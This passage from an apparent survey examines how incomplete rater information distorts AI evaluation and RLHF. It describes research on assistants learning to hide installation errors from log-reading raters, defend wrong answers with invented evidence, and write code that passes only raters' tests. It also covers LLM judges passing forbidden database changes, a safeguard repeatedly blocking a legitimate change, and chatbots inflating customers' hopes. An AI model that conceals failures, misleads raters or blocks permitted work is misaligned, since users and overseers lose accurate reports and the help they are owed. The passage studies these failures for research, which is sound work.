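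The labels changed even more than the agreement among workers did. Usefulness labels from workers who saw no earlier messages matched those from workers who saw seven in only 14.63% of cases. If both groups had chosen randomly among the three levels with equal probability, a third of the labels would have matched. The mismatch was this large even though workers within each group agreed reasonably well.

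The user's first request worked as well as the full context for rating relevance and better for rating usefulness, and it gave raters far less to read. This is probably because people in ReDial tend to keep one preference throughout. If a user first asked for a comedy but later wanted documentaries, showing only the first request would mislead every rater in the same direction. GPT-4's versions did worse. The researchers had to regenerate 15 summaries that left out too many of the films, and workers complained that the summaries lost the user's emotion. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and a newer one might write better summaries.

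Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the original film seekers, so they could measure only whether workers agreed with each other, not whether they were right. Asking outside raters more questions doesn't obviously help. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found a strong halo effect in ratings of recommender transcripts. Raters scored each quality separately, but many of those scores reflected one general impression.

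### A precedent from machine translation

Shifted labels matter most when they change which system ranks higher, as happened in machine translation several years earlier. In 2018 a Microsoft team reported that its Chinese–English system had reached parity with professional translators on news, based on raters' judgments of isolated sentences. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators compare the same human and machine translations, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole articles.

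When the translators compared single sentences, they had no significant preference for which version expressed the meaning better. Leaving ties aside, they chose the human translation in 86 of 189 comparisons. When they compared whole articles, they chose it in 104 of 178, a statistically significant preference. In one article, the human translator consistently called an app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one sentence cannot notice that the name changes.

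Läubli and colleagues had also replaced crowd workers with professionals and scores with pairwise choices. The tie on single sentences remained after both changes, so the most likely explanation for the new result is that the raters saw whole articles. The experiment was small, and agreement between the translators was low, with kappas from 0.13 to 0.32.

### Contextualized evaluations

The context the translators lacked was in the rest of the article, but for a question like the one about coffee there is often nothing more to show raters, because the user typed one line and left. Malaviya and colleagues therefore generated the context. They sampled 3,580 questions from five collections used to test language models and had GPT-4o sort them into overlapping types. It labelled 76% of them open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% incomplete.

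Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) then labelled which questions needed context, and all three picked the same 1,881. For each of these, one of the models wrote up to ten follow-up questions with possible answers. If someone wanted help with a pumpkin pie, for example, the follow-up questions might cover whether it should be vegan and how many people it should serve. The researchers kept only the follow-up questions that all three models marked as important. GPT-4o chose one answer to each so that the answers described a consistent user.

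They compared three pairs of models in three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the evaluators had the context; in the second, only the evaluators had it; in the third, both did. For each pair and condition, three people judged each of 100 questions, and five LLM judges covered the full set. The table gives the percentage of questions each model won by majority vote, and the rest were ties.

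| Pair | Evaluators | No context | Context for evaluators only | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| | LLM judges | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | LLM judges | 47.4–47.1 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | LLM judges | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

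When only the evaluators had the context, the human raters reversed none of the three rankings, while the LLM judges reversed all three (one of them from a near tie). When the models also had the context, the human raters reversed two rankings and the LLM judges reversed one.

Giving the context only to evaluators is the cleaner test of how a rater's missing context affects ratings, because the replies stay the same. When the models also get the context, they write new replies, and a reversal may mean only that one model adapts better to instructions. So the human results give little support to the idea that a rater's missing context is enough to reverse a ranking, though the samples were too small to rule it out. Gemini's 49% to 40% lead over GPT-4o without context, for example, was 40 wins to 33, a gap that chance could easily produce.

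Context also made evaluators agree more often with the majority verdict. Agreement rose by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points among people, though only the largest increase was statistically significant. It rose by 2.7 to 10.9 points among LLM judges, and all of those increases were significant. The LLM judges almost stopped declaring ties. People declared more ties when the models writing the replies also had the context, perhaps because both replies then served the user well enough.

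Evaluators also had to explain their choices. With context, both people and LLM judges cited content more often, and the share of explanations citing surface qualities such as tone, length or formatting fell by 5 to 7 points. But the context conditions also changed the task. People first had to check each reply against every follow-up answer, and LLM judges were told to favour the reply that fit more of those answers. GPT-4o, which sorted the explanations, counted "adherence to context" as content. Some of the shift away from style, and some of the extra agreement, may therefore come from using the follow-up answers as a checklist.

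Other work also reports mixed results on how LLM judges use context. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), an explanation of the user's request made no significant difference to safety judgments on one set of prompts but consistently improved them on another. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) tested models on pairs of replies where a change of context should reverse the preference. The models benefited from context but sometimes failed to give it full weight.

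### The default user

Malaviya and colleagues also tested which users a model's replies suit when it knows nothing about them. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how relevant GPT-4o's default replies were to different kinds of user, and gave the highest ratings for young and middle-aged adults, people on higher incomes and people from Western cultures. Human ratings of 25 questions per attribute correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for income, so the finding about income has the weakest support.

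*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) describes a similar habit in newer models answering financial questions. When the context lacks a fact about the user, the model substitutes a default, which can be quite arbitrary. Swapping the columns of a table changed which plan the model put first in 61 of 84 pairs. The habit varies between models, and some of the omissions didn't recur in GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

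A rater without the user's context will have trouble noticing when a reply assumes the wrong kind of user. If the assistant writes for a healthy, well-off adult and the rater pictures the same adult, the reply looks fine to the rater.

### Generated contexts are guesses too

One objection to contextualized evaluations is that they replace the rater's guess about the user with a language model's. Malaviya and colleagues had 251 people check the contexts for 154 of the questions. By majority vote, they judged about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic. But "realistic" means only that someone could plausibly give those answers, so the check doesn't measure how many users would.

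Other studies suggest that the guesses are skewed. *The Personality Trap* (2026) found that the personas language models produced were disproportionately young, educated, white and Western, with progressive views. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated survey answers with real ones and found that a model could look accurate for a whole population while failing for individuals and exaggerating the differences between demographic groups. If the generated contexts have the same skew, they may also leave out the people whom a blind rater forgets.

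The objection is right about the weights, q(u), but much weaker against the separate scores, v(y, u). The antioxidant reply scores 2 for someone with high blood pressure whether such people make up 10% of askers or half of them. If the two scores are recorded separately, anyone who later learns the true shares can recalculate the average, which they couldn't do from the 5.6 alone. With equal shares, for example, the average is 4. Raters also all get the same written context, and others can inspect it.

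This defence covers only the kinds of user someone thought to include, and the rater still has to imagine what the person described would want. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read a persona description and judged which of two answers to a coding question served that persona better. A real programmer who fits the description might disagree with their verdicts.

Researchers can avoid inventing context by starting from questions that already contain it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) takes complete requests to research agents, removes technical terms, limits on scope or the user's preferences, and scores the answers to both versions against the complete request, which tells the evaluator what the user wanted. The cuts are artificial, and people in a hurry may leave out different things.

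## What happens when raters cannot see what the assistant did?

A rater who knows exactly what the user wanted may still see only part of what the assistant did and have to infer the rest. This is called partial observability. When a chatbot searches the web, its user sees the answer but not the pages behind it, and can still click thumbs up or thumbs down. An assistant that works in a terminal or a booking system does most of its work out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF teaches an assistant under these conditions.

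### The return the rater believes in

In their model, a state is everything that is true of the assistant's surroundings at one moment, whether or not anyone sees it. A task runs through a sequence of states, called a history, h. Each state carries a reward, which represents how much the rater really values it, and the rewards along a history add up to its return, G(h). The assistant sees every state, but the rater sees only O(h). The observation function O turns the history into, for example, the lines of a log file, and different histories can produce the same log.

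The rater therefore needs a belief about what happened. B(h′ | O(h)) is the probability that the rater gives to history h′ after reading the log. The return the rater thinks the assistant achieved is the average over those possibilities:

G_obs(h) = Σ B(h′ | O(h)) × G(h′).

The rater's choice between two logs follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with these estimates as the scores. Standard RLHF treats the choices as if the rater had seen everything, so with enough data it learns G_obs (up to a constant) instead of G. Training then favours the policy (the rule for choosing actions) whose logs look best on average.

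The formula has the same form as the blind score for the coffee question, with possible histories in place of possible users. Training an assistant doesn't change who asks about coffee, but it does change the actions behind a given log, and the rater may go on reading that log as before. Lang and colleagues show that a perfectly rational rater who knew the assistant's policy would make no error on average, because the rater would already allow for whatever the assistant tends to hide. Ratings can be wrong on average when the rater's belief about the assistant's behavior doesn't match what it actually does.

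### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure two errors for each history. The overestimation error, E⁺, is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error, E⁻, is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. They then compare the policy RLHF selects with the truly best policy.

*Deceptive inflation* means that the selected policy has a higher average E⁺ than the best policy and also a higher average G_obs. The assistant appears to have done better than it did, and it benefits from that false impression. The definition doesn't require intent on the assistant's part.

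*Overjustification* means that the selected policy has a lower average E⁻ and a lower average G. The assistant corrects an unfairly low impression, but performs worse in doing so. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student with a one-hour weekly meeting. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next. Instead, the student spends the full hour going through the work in detail, which leaves the supervisor better informed but the student worse off.

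They prove that, when each history always produces the same log, a mistaken choice by RLHF must involve at least one of these failures. The proof takes a few lines. For every history,

G_obs = G + E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly best over one that is. The selected policy has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G, so its average E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Its average E⁺ is therefore higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its average E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification, or both.

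### A failed installation

In their worked example, an assistant installs a graphics driver. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards) with normal logging, or try to install CUDA with an added instruction that discards error messages. The rater reads only the log. With the penalty for hiding an error set at 1 point, as in their experiments, these are the possible outcomes after the driver is installed:

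| What happened | True return | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant stopped | 1 | driver installed |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | driver installed |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | driver installed, CUDA error |
| CUDA installed, with either kind of logging | 11 | driver installed, CUDA installed |

The cases in the top two rows produce the same log. Let q be the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure after seeing that log. The rater values the log at (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−5) = 1 − 6q, and a visible error at −4. Hiding a failure therefore scores higher than showing it whenever 1 − 6q > −4, or q < 5/6. Even a rater who is 80% sure that the assistant hid a failure scores it higher than if the error had been visible. With a penalty of r points for concealment, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), so a larger penalty deters concealment at a lower q. At r = 5, the threshold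 is 50%.

The next table gives the average value of each policy, first in truth and then as the rater sees it.

| Chance that CUDA installs | View | Stop | Attempt, errors shown | Attempt, errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | True value | 1 | **3.5** | 3 |
| | Rater with q = 10% | 0.4 | 3.5 | **5.7** |
| | Rater with q = 50% | −2 | 3.5 | **4.5** |
| | Rater with q = 90% | −4.4 | **3.5** | 3.3 |
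| 10% | True value | **1** | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| | Rater with q = 10% | 0.4 | −2.5 | **1.5** |
| | Rater with q = 50% | −2 | −2.5 | **−0.7** |
| | Rater with q = 90% | −4.4 | **−2.5** | −2.9 |

When CUDA has an even chance of installing, the assistant should attempt it openly, but RLHF teaches this only if the rater is very suspicious. At q = 50%, the hidden attempt is worth 3 points but looks worth 4.5, an overestimation of 1.5 points.

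When the CUDA installation will probably fail, the assistant should stop after installing the driver, but RLHF won't teach it to do so, however suspicious the rater is. A hidden attempt always looks better to the rater than stopping, because it leaves the same log as stopping when it fails, and it occasionally succeeds. If the rater is very suspicious, RLHF selects an open attempt that will probably fail, because the visible error proves that the assistant hid nothing. The assistant loses 3.5 points on average to provide that proof, which is overjustification. Telling raters to be more suspicious therefore isn't a general solution.

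A companion example reverses the logging, so a successful installation is silent and only errors appear. The assistant installs the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success is worth 5 points and failure −1, and the assistant can switch on a long log that confirms success but loses 1 point for annoying the rater. With an even chance of success, a quiet attempt is actually best, at 2 points on average. But a rater who sees silence and is 90% confident that NumPy is there gives 4.5 points to an assistant that never tried. If the rater is only 10% confident, the assistant gets the best rating by using the long log, which is worth 1.5. The quiet attempt is not rated highest at any level of confidence, because doing nothing produces the same silence without the risk of a visible error.

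Lang and colleagues tested these toy problems with a simulated rater that behaved as the formulas assume. The policy switched as predicted in the CUDA case and nearly always in the NumPy case. The experiments confirm the derivation but don't show how often people rate this way. Lang and colleagues concede that real raters don't compute expected returns, though they expect the practical problems to be at least as bad.

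### Correcting for the rater's beliefs

If developers knew B exactly, they could treat each rating as a judgment of what the rater thought had happened. A high score for a quiet log would then count as approval of the imagined success, not of the hidden failure. This may still not recover the rater's true preferences, because the rater's choices depend only on the average value, for each log, of the histories the rater considers possible. Two return functions that give the same averages lead to the same choices, so no amount of data can separate them.

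Lang and colleagues call what remains the ambiguity and write it as

ker B ∩ im Γ.

Here ker B contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the rater's belief for every log, and im Γ contains every set of returns that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. If zero is the only element in both sets, the choices determine G up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

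In the CUDA example, the rater's choices remain ambiguous even if the learning system has a perfect model of the rater, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether error messages are on or off. Suppose the rater thinks the two settings equally likely and values success at 11 under either. The system could infer that success is worth 21 with messages off and 1 with messages on. The average is still 11, so this inference fits every choice the rater will make. If failure is worth −5 with messages off and −4 with messages on, and the chance of success is even, the system would value an attempt with messages off at 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8 and one with messages on at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5. It would therefore learn to hide errors.

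The NumPy example leaves no such room, because only the silence after Python is uncertain, and the value of stopping there follows from other logs that the rater is certain how to read. If the rater is 90% confident that silence means success and values the silence 4.5 points above stopping, a silent success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 points more than stopping.

Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four versions of the examples. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while the corrected procedure found it in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck because the mathematics did not determine the answer. They also prove that where no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. The larger obstacle is that raters don't have probabilities over every possible history, and nobody could write them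 all down if they did.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace histories with features, the few properties of an outcome that a rater cares about. In one of their examples, from a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know that these evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the approval as evidence that grasping is good and stop rewarding the hand for hovering.

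In this version, the rater's score for an observation o is

Σ ε(o, f) × R(f),

summed over features f, where ε(o, f) is how strongly the rater believes feature f to be present and R(f) is how much the rater likes it. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity about the returns. Suppose a rater thinks every careful robot is also slow. The scores then reveal only the combined value of care and slowness, which is a problem if a robot can be careful and fast.

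Developers don't know the rater's actual list of features either. Lang and Forré show that a richer model can replace the true one if it is complete and can express every pattern of values and ratings that the true one allows. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model. The proposal is theoretical, and they leave empirical testing to future work.

Their features also cover a rater who sees everything but can't interpret it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof that is too advanced for them. The original model counts only value realised during the task, whereas *RLHS* (2025) deals with raters who mispredict the consequences of the assistant's help. The original model also treats what the rater knows as fixed. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) instead models a contest between an assistant and a monitor.

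### Convincing answers and hurried raters

The clearest experiment with human raters limited only their time. Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF raised approval much faster than correctness, hired 35 people through a freelancing site to check answers about passages of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words). Each person saw the passage, a question, two possible answers, and a model's choice with its argument, then decided which answer was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs written by a model, which they could run on their own test inputs. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

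| Task | Reward in training based on | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | people's judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages | general preferences between chatbot replies | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | a program's results on two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

With one of the rewards, the raters ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than choosing between the two answers at random. They also became more confident in their mistakes. With the reward based on general preferences, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Wen and colleagues calculated that share only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise.

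The programming experiment shows the mechanism most directly. Raters in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest of the benchmark's roughly 34 tests per problem. After training, the model produced more programs that were partly wrong but passed the tests raters wrote. We can treat those tests as the observation function. A correct program and one that breaks on large inputs produce the same test results, so the rater gives both the same score. The trained model's programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. With the passages, the model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments.

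The programming reward was based on two easy tests, which favored programs that were good at easy tests, but it correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one rater's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). Haste in the training data does not fully explain the rise in wrong verdicts either, because the largest rise came from one of the rewards for the passages, which was based on judgments that people had made without a time limit.

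The experiment dates from 2024 and used two small models, so its percentages don't describe current assistants. Research on assistants that act through tools has since found a related weakness in LLM judges, even though they don't get tired or run out of time.

### Evidence the judge had but did not use

Im's study of customer-service assistants, a single-author preprint from November 2026, compares evaluators that had access to different information. It covers 2,160 conversations from the tau2-bench benchmark (90 tasks, two assistants, four arrangements of safeguards and three repetitions). Four automatic evaluators scored all the conversations, and the two human labellers judged 120. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with the human labels on whether the assistant had handled the task correctly. The agreement rates are weighted to represent the full set.

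| Evaluator | What it could access | Agreement with people | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scoring | the correct final database and the required actions | 82% | 0 |
| Boundary evaluator | whether the task called for a change, and whether one occurred | 77% | 0 |
| LLM judge | the conversation and the tool calls | 58% | 11 |
| LLM judge with policy | the same, plus the company's policy | 62% | 11 |

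The LLM judge and the benchmark agreed on only 56.2% of conversations, although developers often use such a judge as a substitute when no answer key exists. Asking the judge again wouldn't have helped, since it repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time. Most of its errors were too lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed. Some of these disagreements are the benchmark's mistakes, but the human labels confirm that the judge was lenient. It passed work that people had failed in an estimated 40% of all conversations, and failed work that people had passed in only 2%.

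Im's software cut each tool result to 600 characters and removed the middle of long transcripts before the judge saw them. This doesn't explain most of the misses, because the judge still passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes when it had the full transcripts. When it also had the policy, it passed all 11. It then had both the rule and the tool call that broke it, but still passed conversations like the one about the wrongly cancelled reservation, which ended politely.

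The boundary evaluator is a simple rule that uses no AI model. Its perfect score needs a caveat, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if an unexpected change had taken place, which is what the rule checks for. The rule also uses one fact per task from the answer key, which the judge never received. On the wider question of whether the assistant was right to change data or leave it alone, people found 53 failures and the rule caught 24. In most of the cases it missed, the assistant was supposed to make a change and did, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

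So a rater can have evidence and still misuse it. In the model of Lang and colleagues, O determines what reaches the rater and B what the rater makes of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge Im tried, shows another way to misuse evidence. Without the policy, it failed 34 of those 53 wrong decisions (64%) and 11 of the 55 fully correct conversations (20%). With the policy, it failed 51 of the 53 (96%), but also 40 of the 55 (73%). The policy made this judge stricter but worse at telling good conversations from bad ones, as the gap between the two failure rates shrank from 44 percentage points to 23.

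In other cases, missing evidence was the problem. In some of Im's conversations, an AI safeguard checked each database change before it took effect. It read a digest that kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, so the digest left it out. The safeguard rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly on the ground that the conversation didn't confirm the status, and the system then ended the conversation without making the change. The LLM judge passed that conversation too. Im didn't rerun the test with a longer digest, so we don't know how many such errors that would prevent.

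The study is narrow. The two labellers were Im and a colleague, the customers were simulated, and all the judges came from one company. Policy compliance also remained hard for all four evaluators to judge. None matched the human labels more often than a rule that always answered "compliant", which would have matched them 69% of the time.

### Trajectory and end state

The benchmark's score depends on the end state, the condition of the database when the assistant has finished. The LLM judge reads the trajectory, the record of messages and tool calls. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) compared these two kinds of evidence when looking for harm caused by assistants. They used the same judge model and definition of harm throughout and changed only what the judge could read.

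Judges reading the trajectory and judges reading the end state missed different harms. In one example from the paper, an assistant sends a slide deck to the mailing group the user named. The trajectory looks like routine office work, and only the group's membership list shows that it includes an outsider. In other cases, the harm was in what the assistant had agreed to do, which left the end state unchanged. Neither the trajectory nor the end state was the better source in every setting.

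Counting an alarm from either judge caught more harm than relying on one of them. A single judge given both sources did not do as well as this combination. It gathered less evidence than the judge that could only inspect the end state, so it again failed to use what was available. Combining the judges also means accepting the false alarms of both.

The assistant also writes part of the trajectory. Lang and colleagues left this out of their model by assuming that the rater's observations depend only on the state of the world, though they speculate that future assistants might influence raters more directly by reporting their own results. Even in the simple case of Dana's meeting, the assistant's reply is the rater's only evidence of what happened to the calendar. Setia and colleagues found signs that a judge reading the trajectory misses more when the task describes the actions as authorised,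 while a judge reading the end state is unaffected. They had too few runs to rule out chance.

The end state doesn't show how the assistant reached an answer. An assistant asked whether anyone wrote a report on an incident might search only one of three archives and answer no. The answer may be true, but the assistant had no good grounds for it. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a case in which two LLM judges gave a plausible answer at least 0.85 out of 1, although the record of tool calls showed that the assistant had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. Flynt's scoring tool, which checks such records against fixed rules, gave the answer zero. This is a single case chosen by the tool's author. The tool also needs someone to specify beforehand which sources an assistant must check and which it may use.

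## When should raters know more than the assistant did?

A single score often mixes two questions, whether the help was reasonable given what the assistant knew and whether it served the person. The answers can differ, because an assistant can be right without good grounds or wrong despite having them. A rater needs different information to answer each question.

Let V(a, w) be what action a is worth to the principal if the situation is w. The assistant doesn't know w, but its information set X_S makes some situations likelier than others. The quality of its decision is the expected value

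D(a) = Σ P(w | X_S) × V(a, w),

summed over the situations that X_S leaves open. The resulting benefit is V(a, w*), where w* is the actual situation. The probabilities P are those a careful reader of X_S would assign. If they were the assistant's own, it could excuse any blunder by having been sure of itself.

The two scores conflict for Dana's meeting. Suppose that, given the calendar and Sam's email, there is a 90% chance that the right day is Friday and a 5% chance that it is Monday. The right day is worth 10 points to Dana, and a wrong day that she doesn't notice in time is worth −20. Asking her first always leads to the right day but interrupts her, so it is worth 6. The right day is actually Monday because of the phone call.

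| Action | Expected value given X_S | Resulting value |
|---|---|---|
| Move the meeting to Friday | 7 | −20 |
| Ask Dana first | 6 | 6 |
| Guess Monday | −18.5 | 10 |

Moving the meeting to Friday is the best decision but has the worst result, and the reverse is true of the guess. A rater with matched information can fill in the first numerical column, but would give full marks to an assistant that left Dana waiting for someone who wasn't coming. Only a rater who knows about the phone call can fill in the second column.

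Luck matters less over many cases. In 100 requests like this one, following the email would be right about 90 times and earn 90 × 10 − 10 × 20 = 700 points, an average of 7 per request, which matches the expected value. Developers who train or compare assistants on thousands of outcomes can therefore use resulting benefit with little distortion from luck, as long as the scores are proportional to the benefit. Someone judging a single conversation can't rely on this averaging.

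### Advice that is safe for most people

Raters who see only what the assistant saw can misjudge how much it benefits users, even over many cases, if that information hides a group of users whom the help harms. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get in shape for a big event. A reply recommending a moderate calorie deficit is fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner but dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

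GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 48 questions about health and personal finance with no information about the user. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable people had several risks that made each other worse, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the person in a profile. Contextualized evaluations also give the judge a description of the user, but here professionals wrote the descriptions. The scores below are averaged over the three models.

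| Whom the judge rated for | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| A generic user, no profile | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| High vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

On this scale 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". For health advice, the generic score is close to the score for the least vulnerable people. An equal mix of the three groups would average 4.1, so the judge without a profile apparently rated the advice as if it were for someone in fairly good circumstances. Most people who ask may be in such circumstances, but the generic score is a poor guide to how safe the advice is for the others.

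The score of 3 estimates how well the advice would serve the person asking. It doesn't show that the models reasoned badly, because they couldn't know who that person was. But users often mention their circumstances, so in a second study Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five details from the profile to the question and collected new replies. They chose the details from two rankings. In each of the eight subject areas, 100 regular users of language models ranked 14 facts by how likely they would be to mention them, and ten professionals ranked the same facts by relevance to safe advice.

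For highly vulnerable users, the added details raised the score from about 3 to almost 4, still about one point below the score from the judge without a profile. The choice of ranking made no significant difference. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance, so the facts people said they would disclose were mostly the ones professionals wanted to know. People might disclose less when typing a question in a hurry than they said they would in a ranking exercise.

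In the second study, the judge still had all 14 facts, while the models had at most five. The remaining gap could come from the missing facts or from poor use of the disclosed ones. Another judge, rating for the same person but given only the disclosed facts, could help separate these explanations.

All these scores came from one LLM judge, o3, which Kempermann and colleagues had not formally validated against human raters. They refined its prompt by reading its reasoning on pilot examples, and they warn that the exact numbers depend on the prompt, the scale and the judge model. The drop for highly vulnerable users appeared for all three models in both fields, so a quirk of one model's replies probably didn't cause it. But if o3 marks advice down whenever a profile mentions illness or debt, that would also produce a drop for every model in both fields.

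### Raised hopes and simulated outcomes

A profile shows the rater who the user is, but not how things turned out after the conversation. A user who rates an assistant at the end of a conversation usually doesn't know this either and has to predict it, partly from what the assistant has just told them. *RLHS* argues that training on such ratings therefore rewards an assistant for raising the user's hopes.

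Their term for what the user expects at that moment is foresight value. In simplified form, it is

Σ b(w | conversation) × V(choice, w),

where b is the user's belief after the conversation. Hindsight value replaces b with probabilities that don't depend on what the assistant said. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the chance that a certain set has it is 30%. Buying it is worth 1 point if it does and −1 if it doesn't. (These probabilities are invented.) If the assistant praises the set until the customer is 90% sure, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. An honest reply that leads the customer to buy nothing is worth 0, so it loses to the praise at the end of the conversation and wins once the customer knows the outcome.

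The remedy is to show the rater an outcome before asking for a rating. Real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful to collect, so the researchers simulated them. In their training data, a language model played a customer who consulted the chatbots of two shops and decided what to buy. The same language model, used as a world model, then supplied the outcome, and the simulated customer said which shop had served it better. The world model can predict outcomes without reading the conversation, which prevents the assistant from influencing the prediction by talking well.

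With partial hindsight, customers learn only whether the item they bought meets their requirement. Full hindsight, which the paper calls oracle hindsight, gives them all the outcome information, including facts about the items they didn't buy. In one failure case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had one for $950 and another for $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one and called it the only match. The customer bought it and, with partial hindsight, would have learned that it had adjustable racks but not that the other one would have saved them $180.

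The researchers scored true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable item. For a suitable item, the score was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so the more expensive dishwasher scores 770/950 = 0.81. Training a small model, Llama 2 7B, on immediate ratings produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Partial hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18. When the model also served as its own world model, the simulated outcomes were less accurate, but utility was still 0.12.

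Two hundred people then tried chatbots based on Llama 3 8B, 100 for each type of training. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
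| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received similar first ratings, although one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. For that chatbot, the first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility, so collecting more wouldn't have helped.

In this market the benefit was easy to define, because the participants had an assigned requirement and the researchers knew every item's features. A poor career choice or a bad loan may take years to show itself. The paper includes a bound on the error from looking ahead only N steps. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before and the rewards for a step span a range r, the comparison of two assistants is off by at most

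γ^(N+1) × r / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and r = 1, the limit is 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The limit covers only the loss from stopping early and assumes that the steps the rater sees are correct.

Errors in a simulation are a separate problem. The researchers argue that an assistant has no incentive to distort a world model's mistakes if that model never reads the assistant's replies. This holds for what the assistant says about an item, but the assistant also influences which item the customer picks. If the world model consistently overrates one brand, training could still teach the assistant to steer customers towards that brand.

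### The same decision after a bad result

When raters are supposed to judge a decision, it is risky to let them know the outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students 15 medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to 3 (clearly right). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. The mean rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed. Across all the matched pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70 points, even though the students had all the relevant information the decision maker had.

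The experiment was small, and each student saw both versions of a case, so many could remember their earlier rating and repeat it. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. Most participants thought the outcome should count. Those who said it shouldn't still rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success, though the uncertainty is wide (0.21 to 1.08).

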